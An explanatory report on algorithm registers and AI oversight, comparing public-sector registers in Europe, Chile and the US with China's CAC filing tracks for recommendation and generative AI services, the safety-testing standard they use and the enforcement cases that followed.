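# Algorithm registers and the oversight of deployed AI systems

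## What an algorithm register is and how it could support enforcement

An algorithm register is an official list of the algorithms or AI systems that organisations use, with prescribed information about each. Most registers cover government. Ministries, tax offices, police forces and city councils use software to sort applications, estimate risks and answer questions, and the people affected often don't know that software was involved. A register at least lets them find out. Amsterdam and Helsinki made the idea known when they launched their registers in 2020. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) counted 75 active registers worldwide.

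Many supporters hope that registers will support enforcement as well as provide information. An official who knows that a system exists can inspect it and, with the right powers, have it changed or switched off. Enforcement here means action by a regulator, court or oversight office that stops, changes or punishes the use of a system, or punishes a failure to register it.

### What an entry holds, and who writes and reads it

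A Chilean family with a school-age child can encounter several of these systems within a few years, as Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena describe. A chatbot helps the parents look up schools, an algorithm in the education ministry's admission system assigns the child a place, and an early warning system later identifies pupils at risk of dropping out. Suppose a software company built the warning system and the ministry runs it. The company is then the provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the ministry is the deployer, the party that uses it in its own work. Identifying at-risk pupils is one use case, meaning one application of AI to one task. If the ministry also used the same model to choose which schools to inspect, that one system would have two use cases, so the number of entries in a register can differ a good deal from the number of systems.

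An entry for the warning system would almost certainly give its name, a short description of what it does and the office responsible. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found these three fields in 69, 68 and 52 registers respectively, more often than any others. The rest of their ten most common fields are:

- the techniques behind the system
- its status (pilot, in use, retired)
- its data sources
- whether the agency built it or an outside developer did
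- a contact
- whether it uses personal data
- information about the source code

Algorithm registers vary widely in how much detail they give. A Chilean register run by a university has 17 fields on its website, while some British entries have 72, many of them a paragraph long or more.

Those figures come from *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a companion to the survey with the same title. The companion draws on interviews with people who run, supply or use registers in Chile, the EU and the UK. In the UK, staff of the body that uses the tool write the entry. Several people gather the answers, usually over weeks and possibly months. Lawyers, policy staff, press officers and senior officials then typically clear the text, much as they would clear a press release, and a central team checks it for gaps and for wording that readers could misunderstand.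 As the team described the procedure, no outsider tests whether the tool behaves as its owner describes.

In Chile, by contrast, research assistants at the university compile the register's entries from press releases, tender documents and social media, and a committee decides each month which to admit. These outside authors have less reason than officials to flatter a system, but they mostly see only what is already public. Officials see everything but may withhold some of it for legitimate reasons. For example, staff of the ACM, a Dutch regulator, explained on the government website NL Digital Government that they describe some of their algorithms only in broad terms because full detail could undermine their oversight work.

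Arriagada and Garrido found that readers included officials looking for ideas, academics looking for cases, journalists, and lecturers who wanted examples for class, but hardly any ordinary citizens. There was little evidence of who read the British register, and the team had no visitor statistics. One team member recalled from earlier research that people like to know the information is available even if they will never read it, because they expect experts to look and raise the alarm. Relying on experts in this way is sensible only if they do look. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) goes further, arguing that registers cannot provide meaningful accountability without a clear idea of who their readers are and what they need to know.

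### Three designs

Registers with similar names can work differently. In China, a company must file information about certain algorithms and AI services with the internet regulator as a condition of offering them to the public. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes this as approval before market entry. A company that fails to file or to meet the requirements can have its launch blocked. The regulator receives a detailed file, but the public sees little more than the developer's name and the stated purpose.

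Governments also keep public registers of their own systems. In Britain, central government bodies must contribute to the register, but Pi and colleagues found that no regulator approves the entries, that a body may use a tool whatever its entry contains, and that there are no penalties for non-compliance. They class the Dutch national register as voluntary. Outsiders can learn far more from these registers than from the Chinese one, but no specific person or body is required to read them.

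An organisation keeps an internal inventory to know which algorithms it is running. Banks have long kept central lists of their financial models to track shortcomings and ensure that each model has been validated, according to *Beyond transparency*, an article by Dutch consultants in *Compact*. An organisation can publish part of its inventory and keep the rest internal. The US federal inventories are the largest public example. A 2020 executive order required every agency to list its AI use cases, except classified and sensitive ones, and agencies post the lists on their websites. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found that the lists had between two and 23 fields.

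### How many registers there are, and what they leave out

The survey behind these figures was a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that merged its work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2024. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena looked for online lists that gave at least minimal details of systems in the executive branch, such as their names, users and purposes. They found 83, of which 75 were active and the others unfinished or defunct. National bodies published 49 and local or regional bodies 17. The rest came from civil society and private organisations (eight), universities (five) and supranational bodies (four).

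The United States had 37 of the active registers, the Netherlands 14, France four and Colombia three. Africa had none. Much of the American lead comes from counting each federal agency's inventory separately. The survey also excludes lists of private-sector algorithms, which leaves out the whole Chinese system. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, still gave the totals of 83 and 75, but it is more likely that nobody has repeated the count than that growth has stopped.

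Most of the registers listed only a few systems, and some had no entries. A Colombian dashboard had been offline since May 2023 because the government had not renewed a software licence. The survey found no register with either of the two kinds of information that matter most for oversight: whom a system had helped or harmed, and whether officials ever overturned the decisions made with it.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), a larger study with similar findings, sorted 8,368 records covering 72 countries into 23 common fields. Few registers had fields for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation. The study distinguishes between fields the form never contained and fields the agency left blank, which is useful because the remedies differ. A government can add a missing field by redesigning the form,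 but somebody has to chase the agency to fill in a blank one. The longer forms often had many blanks. Where several lists covered the same country, they shared only some of their systems, which strongly suggests that none was complete. The study also cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, while three had a mandatory register of use cases and ten had a voluntary one.

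*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) audits Germany's two main searchable algorithm registers against a checklist of transparency goals and concludes that both probably need several changes before they are useful for transparency.

### From a listing to an act of enforcement

For a register to lead to enforcement, several things have to happen in order. Suppose the school warning system wrongly flags children from poor districts.

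1. The ministry lists the system.
2. The entry is accurate: it describes what the system does, with which data, and how much weight staff give to the result.
3. The entry carries a risk label, so that a reader with thousands of entries knows to start with this one.
4. Someone with power over the ministry, such as a data protection authority, reads it.
5. That person acts, by ordering a change, suspending the system or imposing a fine.

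Losses add up quickly along such a chain. If each of the five steps worked for four out of five of the systems that reached it, only about a third would reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five figure is invented, and for many registers it looks generous. On accuracy, an academic told Arriagada and Garrido about an entry in the EU's repository for a project at Italy's anti-corruption authority, which fieldwork showed had never gone beyond a pilot. On the fourth step, Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, including staff of oversight authorities and watchdog groups, and found that these two groups did not regard the registers as useful. This is probably the most damaging finding for the enforcement case, because the chain depends on these groups using the registers.

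A register can also support enforcement indirectly. A parent, journalist or campaign group can read an entry, ask the ministry for documents and then complain to someone with the power to act. A member of the Chilean team described their register as a starting point for information requests and complaints. Compact is sceptical of relying on this route because it is slow, takes outsiders a lot of effort and may miss some high-risk systems altogether. Filing with a regulator is more direct, since the entry goes straight to an office that can refuse it, but the regulator still depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

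Enforcement can also begin without a register. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, became public before the Netherlands had a national register.

The chain yields four questions for any register:

- What is its coverage, meaning the share of the systems in use, within its scope, that it lists?
- Are the entries accurate, including the risk label, and does anyone besides the author check them?
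- What happens to an organisation that leaves a system out or describes it falsely?
- Is there a recorded case in which an entry, or a missing entry, led someone to stop, change or punish the use of a system?

Measuring coverage requires a count of all systems in use, which the register cannot supply, so the figure has to come from an auditor, a survey or a separate list. An omission can itself be grounds for action, but only where the law requires registration and penalises failure to register. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) reviewed 41 documents on algorithmic transparency and noted that most disclosure schemes are voluntary, and that governments do not properly enforce the mandatory ones. Recorded action needs the most careful interpretation, because a regulator may have settled a matter in private, or an agency may have dropped a dubious tool rather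 than describe it in public, and neither would leave a trace. Conversely, a fine for a system that is on a register does not show that the register contributed to the fine.

### What else registers are for

Enforcement is only one aim of algorithm registers, and some registers never had it. Public trust was a main motive in Chile and the UK, but there is little evidence that registers produce it. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena cite experiments in which people trusted an algorithm more when they received an explanation of it, but they found little research on registers themselves. Register entries also differ from explanations, because a general description of a system cannot tell people why their applications failed. More trust is not always good either. If nobody checks the entries, people have no good reason to be reassured by them. Cath and Jansen (2021) warned early on, in *Dutch Comfort*,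 against romanticising registers as a solution.

The case that registers improve internal control is stronger. To fill in a form, an agency has to find out what it is running, who is responsible and what could go wrong. Compact expects this to take several days per algorithm, though consultants sell help with such work, which may affect the estimate. Some developers told Arriagada and Garrido that they had noticed ethical flaws in their own products only when someone asked what the product was for and how they had built it. Nieuwenhuizen saw a possible disciplining effect inside Dutch public bodies, and concluded that registers are for now "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for those bodies and not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. If she is right, a register could prevent some harm even if nobody outside the agency reads it, but the evidence so far comes from interviews rather than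 a measured drop in bad systems.

Agencies can also learn from one another and avoid paying twice for the same tool. A woman at a hospital in Melipilla, Chile, contacted the university's team about a system she had seen in its register, and ended up meeting the people who had helped another hospital build it. The EU's repository, Public Sector Tech Watch, exists largely for such exchanges. Its staff told Arriagada and Garrido that algorithmic transparency was not one of their goals, so a lack of enforcement cases would not show that it had failed.

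## China's algorithm filing: what companies submit and what is published

In August 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published short descriptions of thirty algorithms that companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, had filed with it. The descriptions were less revealing than press reports of the filings suggested. Reports collected in Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article from the same week, said the internet giants had handed over details of prized and closely guarded software. Weibo, a social network, explained that its list of trending topics adds up popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, remarked that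 someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

The system has grown a great deal since 2022. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 national filings of generative AI services and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to a notice of 20 November, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) (国家网信办 is the CAC's short name in Chinese). The thirty algorithms of 2022 went through a third procedure, which is still in use. English-language accounts often call the three procedures together "the algorithm registry", although they differ in who must use them and how closely officials review submissions.

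### Three rules with the same trigger

The first rule covers recommendation algorithms and took effect on 1 March 2022, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. "Recommendation" has a wide meaning here. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the Chinese lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lists five types: algorithms that generate content, push personalised content, rank and select items, filter search results, and make dispatch decisions, such as which courier gets which order.

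Under Article 24 of this rule, a provider has ten working days from the start of its service to report its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Article 27 adds a security assessment. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that the ten-day deadline suggests the drafters wanted providers to give notice after launch, not seek permission beforehand. Bit Wise read the official documents and spoke to several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

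The second rule covers "deep synthesis" software, which generates synthetic text, speech, music, images or virtual people. The CAC and two ministries issued it on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023 (国家网信办's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022)). Under Article 19, companies follow the existing filing procedure from 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. The rule also extends the filing requirement to "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind other companies' services. Baidu therefore has two filings for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer app and website and one for the products it sells to businesses.

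The third rule, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Article 17 again requires a security assessment and refers to the 2022 filing procedure. Synthetic content and generative AI largely overlap, so the same chatbot can fall under both rules.

All three rules limit the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning services that can shape what people think or get them to act together. This criterion suits a regulator that mainly oversees the spread of information, but it is less suited to the concern behind most Western registers, which is that software will treat an individual unfairly.

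The phrase is also vague, and officials seem to interpret it broadly. Some early filings dealt with the treatment of food delivery workers, which has little to do with public opinion in the ordinary sense. Bit Wise found that the trigger covers practically every generative AI product open to the public. Industry anecdotes suggested that officials had also applied it to some products meant only for business customers.

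### Three tracks

The three rules do not correspond one to one to the three procedures, which is a large part of the confusion.

| Track | What goes through it | Who handles it | How officials check | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation and synthetic-content algorithms that meet the trigger | The CAC, through an online system | Mostly a formality, according to lawyers in 2024 | Nineteen batches of synthetic-content filings by 30 October 2026 |
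| National filing of generative AI services | Generative AI services open to the public | The local office, then the CAC | Documents and direct tests of the model | 1,245 services by 31 October 2026 |
| Local registration | Applications that call a model already on file | The local office | A lighter procedure | 955 applications by 31 October 2026 |

**Algorithm filing** is the original track. The CAC releases the synthetic-content filings in batches, so finding the total means adding them up. The first batch, in June 2023, had 41 algorithms. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported 266 in the February 2024 batch, 394 in April and 492 in June. The seventh batch, in August 2024, had 487. These five batches total 1,680 algorithms. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* shows twelve later batches by 30 October 2026, so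 the full total is very likely in the thousands. A company can file several algorithms for one product, so this total is not directly comparable with the counts of services on the other tracks.

**The national filing of generative AI services** developed alongside the original algorithm filing after the 2023 rule. As written, Article 17 only extended the existing procedure to a new technology, but officials began to ask for far more, and Chinese lawyers started to speak of a "dual registration system". One of them told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." In 2024 the clearest official sign of a second system was that the CAC published these filings separately. It now issues regular notices about them.

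**Local registration** is for applications that add no model of their own. For example, a travel agency that connects its app to a chatbot model already filed by another company registers the app with the local office and may then put it online. Beijing's office added 106 applications in a single notice (网信北京, *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）*, 2026).

This light track is growing fastest. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. Over the next ten months, the first figure rose by two thirds and the second more than doubled. New national filings rose only slightly, from 120 in May and June to 124 in July and August and 133 in September and October, while new registrations rose from 68 to 133 to 224. The figures for the first two periods come from two reports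 by the business news outlet 第一财经, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). A growing share of what Chinese users see therefore relies on tests that officials ran on another company's product. This may be a sensible way to save effort, since the underlying model is the same, but problems that the travel agency adds with its own instructions or data are more likely to go unnoticed.

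Both totals are also cumulative. They include every service that has completed the procedure, even those that companies have since retired.

The CAC requires every generative AI application already online to show, in a prominent place or on its product page, which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and number. This lets users and journalists trace an app to an official record. Few registers in other countries have a similar requirement.

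### One chatbot on its way through the offices

Suppose a company in Chengdu has built a public chatbot that answers questions about health, money and daily life. Most of what outsiders know about the filing process it would go through comes from lawyers Bit Wise interviewed. The lawyers disagreed on some points and said the procedure kept changing, so the details may differ today.

The company typically begins with the ordinary algorithm filing, online. For many algorithms that is the end of the matter. A chatbot open to the public goes on to the cyberspace office of its province. Some lawyers said that the company starts this second stage itself, others that it waits for the authorities to ask. Either way, it has to hand in a set of documents that includes:

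- a report on its own security assessment
- the service agreement for users
- the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data
- its list of blocked keywords
- the set of questions it used to test the model

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot before the public does. Some lawyers said that the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies, which they did not name. No official document explains what the testers ask, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to come first. If the testers are unhappy with the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. No company formally fails, but this process can take a long time, and there is disagreement over whether it makes the filing a licence in practice.

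The provincial office's role is unclear. Some lawyers said it runs tests, while others said it forwards the papers to Beijing, and both may be true of different provinces. The filing is complete only when the CAC accepts it. The provincial office then announces the new service on its WeChat account, and the CAC includes it in a national notice.

Companies stay in contact with the regulator after launch, much as older online platforms do, and may have to return to it when their product changes. In July 2026 the CAC published filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, in a notice that Beijing's office reposted (网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026)). By November Apple had completed a further filing to cover tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A filing can therefore be tied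 to the kind of device as well as to the service. New types of product also bring new rules. Rules on AI services with human-like personalities took effect in July 2026 (植德律师事务所's law firm newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026)), and the CAC's notice of new filings for September and October includes one such service.

### What the chatbot has to pass

The company's self-assessment follows a technical standard. Under an early version from February 2024, providers were to assess their services against the standard and submit the report when they filed (ETO AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies that have to meet the national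 standard helped draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek.

The standard rests on a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from incitement to subvert the state to pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
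- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health
- two failings that matter in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance, namely gross inaccuracy and answers too unreliable to help the user

The Chengdu chatbot deals with health and money, so all five groups apply to it.

The checks start with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the company must examine a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning that it falls under one of the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source. After collection, the company takes a second sample, applies the same limit, and then filters all the remaining data. An assessor later checks the filtered data by hand and with software.

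The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 or more for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the topics of the rest. It also needs a bank of 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of 500 that it must not refuse. The vendor website Tech Jacks Solutions lists the pass marks for these two banks.

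| Check | Sample or question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each medium (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | Bank of at least 2,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
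| Questions to answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The bank of questions that the chatbot is expected to answer prevents a company from passing by having its chatbot refuse anything delicate. The bank must include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. If the chatbot refuses more than 15 of the 300 questions, it fails. The company therefore has to train its model to answer questions about Chinese politics in acceptable terms.

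The 90% pass mark is lower than the others, but it applies to questions that can draw out risky answers, so a 10% failure rate would not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. It also applies to the model's output before any filtering. The finished service has further safeguards, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company should update every week. A model that runs on a phone needs its own security module to review the output and keep logs.

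The company normally writes the question banks, runs the tests and reports the results, so the only independent check is the testing that officials or their contractors do with the test accounts. Each service's three banks contain at least 3,000 questions, so the filings completed for 133 services in September and October 2026 would have included about 400,000 questions even if each company met only the minimum. Officials can hardly repeat all of that testing, so they probably check a sample and rely on the company's report for the rest. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings and was considering full checks only for high-risk models. CSET's translators also doubted how far the regulator could enforce the stricter requirements, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

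Even so, none of the government registers described so far has someone outside the organisation test the system before its entry appears. The safety standard used in the tests mostly covers what a model writes, draws or says, so a chatbot could pass every test and still be a poor basis for deciding who gets a loan.

### What the regulator receives and what it publishes

For the original algorithm filing, outsiders can compare what companies submit with what is published fairly closely, because the CAC posted a user manual for its online system in February 2022. Pekingnology went through the form field by field and translated the public entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The table compares the form with that entry.

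| What the form asks for | What Douyin's public description contains |
|---|---|
| **Company:** name, registration number, address, licence, monthly active users | The name of the product |
| **Product:** what it does, how users reach it, who they are, whether they must give their real names, any earlier official approval | The app recommends content that a user may find interesting |
| **Algorithm:** type, name, version, launch date, field of application, a description of up to 200 characters | A deep-learning model estimates how likely the user is to interact with an item, and the app then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention" |
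| **Input data:** whether it includes biometric or identity information | Device, location and behaviour, including clicks, follows, searches, downloads and purchases; nothing on biometric or identity information |
| **Training data:** names and descriptions of open and in-house datasets | Samples of user behaviour; no dataset has a name |
| **Risks:** a self-assessment report of up to 20 megabytes, and sections on the algorithm's strategy and on preventing risks | One safeguard against "information cocoons": each round of recommendations mixes in some unfamiliar and some random content |

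Douyin's description is better than Weibo's because it specifies which behaviour counts, in more detail than the form's yes-or-no boxes. Douyin does not explain what it means by "intervention", which could be an automatic rule that stops similar videos from following one another, or staff promoting and burying particular items. Article 12 of the 2022 rule encourages "scattering interventions" to avoid harmful effects on users, so Douyin may have borrowed the term from there. The company writes the public text itself and uploads it with the rest of the filing, so it is unsurprising that the text is cautious.

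The CAC receives more than it publishes, though less than the headlines of 2022 implied. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to give the regulator their code or direct access to their algorithms. The two readings of the manual differ on training data, one of the most informative parts of the form. Sheehan and Du understood that companies had to list each dataset and its source, while Pekingnology noted that companies could leave the section blank. The manual has no pictures of the pages on strategy and risk prevention, so what companies write there is unknown, and the self-assessment could be anything from a few stock paragraphs to a serious study.

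It is also uncertain how much officials understood of the filings, at least in the early years. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Sheehan and Du still thought the filings were worthwhile, because officials had not previously known which questions to ask, and even a rough overview of the important algorithms helps them see where to demand more information. The generative AI filing later supported this view to some extent, as the CAC went from requiring a form with a few attachments to testing the models itself.

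The gap between what companies submit and what is published is wider for generative AI. Companies give the regulator a self-assessment, a keyword list, test questions and a chance to try the model. The CAC publishes the names and filing numbers of services that completed the procedure, in lists it updates every couple of months. The lists do not show how a model scored, what officials objected to or how many rounds of review the company needed, and they leave out services that never completed the procedure.

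### What stays outside the filing

The 2023 rule applies to generative AI services offered to the public within China. It does not cover models that a company uses only for its own staff or research models that are never released. A Chinese company can also launch a product abroad first and file at home later. Industry anecdotes show that it is unclear how the rule applies to products for business customers. According to Bit Wise, the hurdles for these products were clearly lower, which might lead some companies to turn to business customers.

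These limits make coverage hard to judge. The Chinese technology news site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that the country had 305 large models and that about 45% of them had completed the filing. That share probably understates coverage, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305, possibly without any plan to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56% of the rest had. Some of the remaining companies were presumably still waiting for a decision or had no public product either. The estimate is also two and a half years old, and the number of filed services has grown roughly ninefold since.

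Most government use also falls outside the filing requirements, the sharpest contrast with the registers in Europe and the United States. A city's chatbot for residents might well meet the trigger because it is open to the public, but software that officials use among themselves does not. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) notes that the CAC and the state planning agency addressed large models in government through separate guidelines in autumn 2025. If a Chinese tax office used an algorithm to pick out suspected fraudsters, as the Dutch one did, none of the three tracks would require it to tell the public.

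## What Chinese regulators have done with the filings

Scholars disagree about whether China's filing requirement for generative AI services is a registration or a licence. If it is a licence, officials can keep a chatbot offline until they are satisfied with it, and most enforcement takes place in private before launch. Enforcement has to come later if officials only record that the chatbot exists, through penalties for companies that did not file or that broke other rules.

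### Registration or licence

Bit Wise quotes two views on whether registration works like licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, relying on lawyers' observations, wrote that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with the CAC's local offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

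The wording of the rules supports Zhang, because the 2023 rule on generative AI refers back to a procedure that companies could complete up to ten working days after launch. But lawyers told Bit Wise that regulators test models before release and send them back for retraining, which supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. An office that only kept a list would have no reason to do either.

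Refusals are harder to use as evidence because no company formally fails. A company stuck in repeated rounds of retraining is no better off than it would be if it had been formally refused, and it may be worse off if it has no written decision to challenge.

Waiting times would help settle the matter, but the CAC's notices do not include the dates on which companies applied. The nearest substitute is the rate of completed filings. Companies had completed 190 by August 2024, a year after the rule took effect, or about 16 a month. In September and October 2026 they completed more than 65 a month. Officials may have become quicker or more lenient, or more companies may have applied. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and to lower companies' compliance costs, which suggests that companies had found the process slow or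 expensive.

Foreign services provide little evidence of how Chinese regulators handle filings. China prohibited the use of ChatGPT on the mainland, Feng reported in the SCMP in 2024 (*China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*). But OpenAI was about to block mainland developers from its models, so the absence of ChatGPT does not show that a regulator turned down an application. Apple is a slightly better example. It released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, and the CAC published the Chinese filing for phones 21 months later, in July 2026. Apple may have spent much of that time on other things, such as finding Chinese partners, and outsiders cannot tell how long the filing took without an application date.

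Zhang and Sheehan probably describe different tracks. Zhang's account fits an app that calls a model already on file and so needs only local registration. Sheehan's fits a company that offers its own model to the public and so in practice needs a licence. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 explain in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that a company can normally add instructions or a library of documents to a filed model and still need only local registration, while substantial retraining may move it to the stricter track. No public rule sets how much retraining that takes, so it can be unclear which track applies.

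### Penalties on paper

The formal penalties for ignoring the generative AI rule are mild. The draft of April 2023 included fines and orders to shut the service down permanently. The consultancy PwC (2023) noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* that the final version dropped both. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials are first to guide the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

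Under Article 31 of the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, a company that fails to file and then refuses to correct this faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. Under Article 33, officials can cancel a filing that a company obtained by hiding facts or submitting false documents, and in serious cases can fine the company the same amounts. Fines of this size would hardly trouble Tencent or ByteDance, but suspension would, and it could put a small company with one product out of business.

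### Companies that had not filed

The best-documented case with a named operator comes from Chongqing, in south-west China. In 2024 the CAC's local branch named Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites, for offering ChatGPT without a safety assessment. The branch summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately. Feng reported that the CAC and local authorities had punished several website operators for similar offences in the first half of that year.

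In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had not registered its AI application or carried out the required safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). 朱 and 吕 describe a similar case, without giving a place, date or name, in which a company built a question-and-answer feature on another firm's filed model and assumed that firm's filing covered it. Local officials found the product during a special inspection and told the company to complete the procedure that applied to it.

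Two more cases appear in a list of ten "typical" ones that the CAC published on 15 September 2026:

- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several firms' models and returned the answers. It had not carried out a security assessment. The local office issued a warning, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with the staff responsible.
- A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI conversations and images. It had not labelled its output as AI-generated, and it had not met the requirements for a security assessment either. Officials ordered the mini-program offline.

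The Sichuan case is a weaker example of regulators enforcing the filing duty than it looks, because the notice lists the missing labels first, and those may have been enough on their own to justify enforcement. The newsletter writer HexCode (2026) treated it mainly as a labelling case in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*. Discussing the Jiangsu websites, HexCode warned companies not to assume that the firm behind the model carries all the legal duties, but added that a product built on someone else's model does not necessarily need its own assessment.

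In both September cases, the CAC cited a missing security assessment and did not mention a missing filing. The 2023 rule imposes both duties in the same article, so a company that skipped one probably skipped the other. But the assessment duty goes back to 2018 regulations on online services that can sway public opinion, and officials could enforce it without a register. The CAC's cases from the previous year look similar. One of the ten in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* involved a technology company in Zhejiang, and the heading again refers to the safety assessment for synthetic content. The Wuxi case is therefore more direct evidence that officials punish failure to register, though the only reported sanction was a summons.

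The summons in Wuxi, the warning in Jiangsu and the shutdowns in Chongqing and Sichuan did not include fines. The other eight cases in the September 2026 list concerned hacked websites, leaked files, facial recognition and similar matters, and six of them ended in fines. This difference is to be expected, since fines were dropped from the generative AI rule during drafting.

### Cases that began with content, data or fraud

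Other actions against AI services had little to do with the filing. In December 2025 officials in Chongqing's Rongchang district penalised an AI platform whose chat function had produced prohibited material. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that the operator had not set up the required security and content-moderation systems. In another Chongqing case, authorities penalised four AI providers under both the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. Because the authorities applied both, it is hard to separate the penalties for unlawful operation from those for unlawful content.

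In spring 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Information Center also cited 35 apps for collecting more personal data than users had authorised or the service needed. The OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) lists two well-known chatbots among them. The centre found the problems by examining apps in an app store over a month, apparently without using the companies' filings.

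The market regulator fined Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000, for running a fake Chinese version of ChatGPT on WeChat and charging users for conversations (Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*). The regulator used competition law, though it could easily have brought a case under the filing rules too, since the service was open to the public.

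### App stores and the filing number

A regulator with a few hundred local offices cannot inspect every app, but a handful of app stores can decide which apps most phone users can install. In an early example, on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rule took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered services related to ChatGPT. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, quote the store's message to developers, which said that such apps needed permits to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, and referred to the rule on synthetic content. The store was therefore enforcing permit requirements in general rather than just the CAC's filing.

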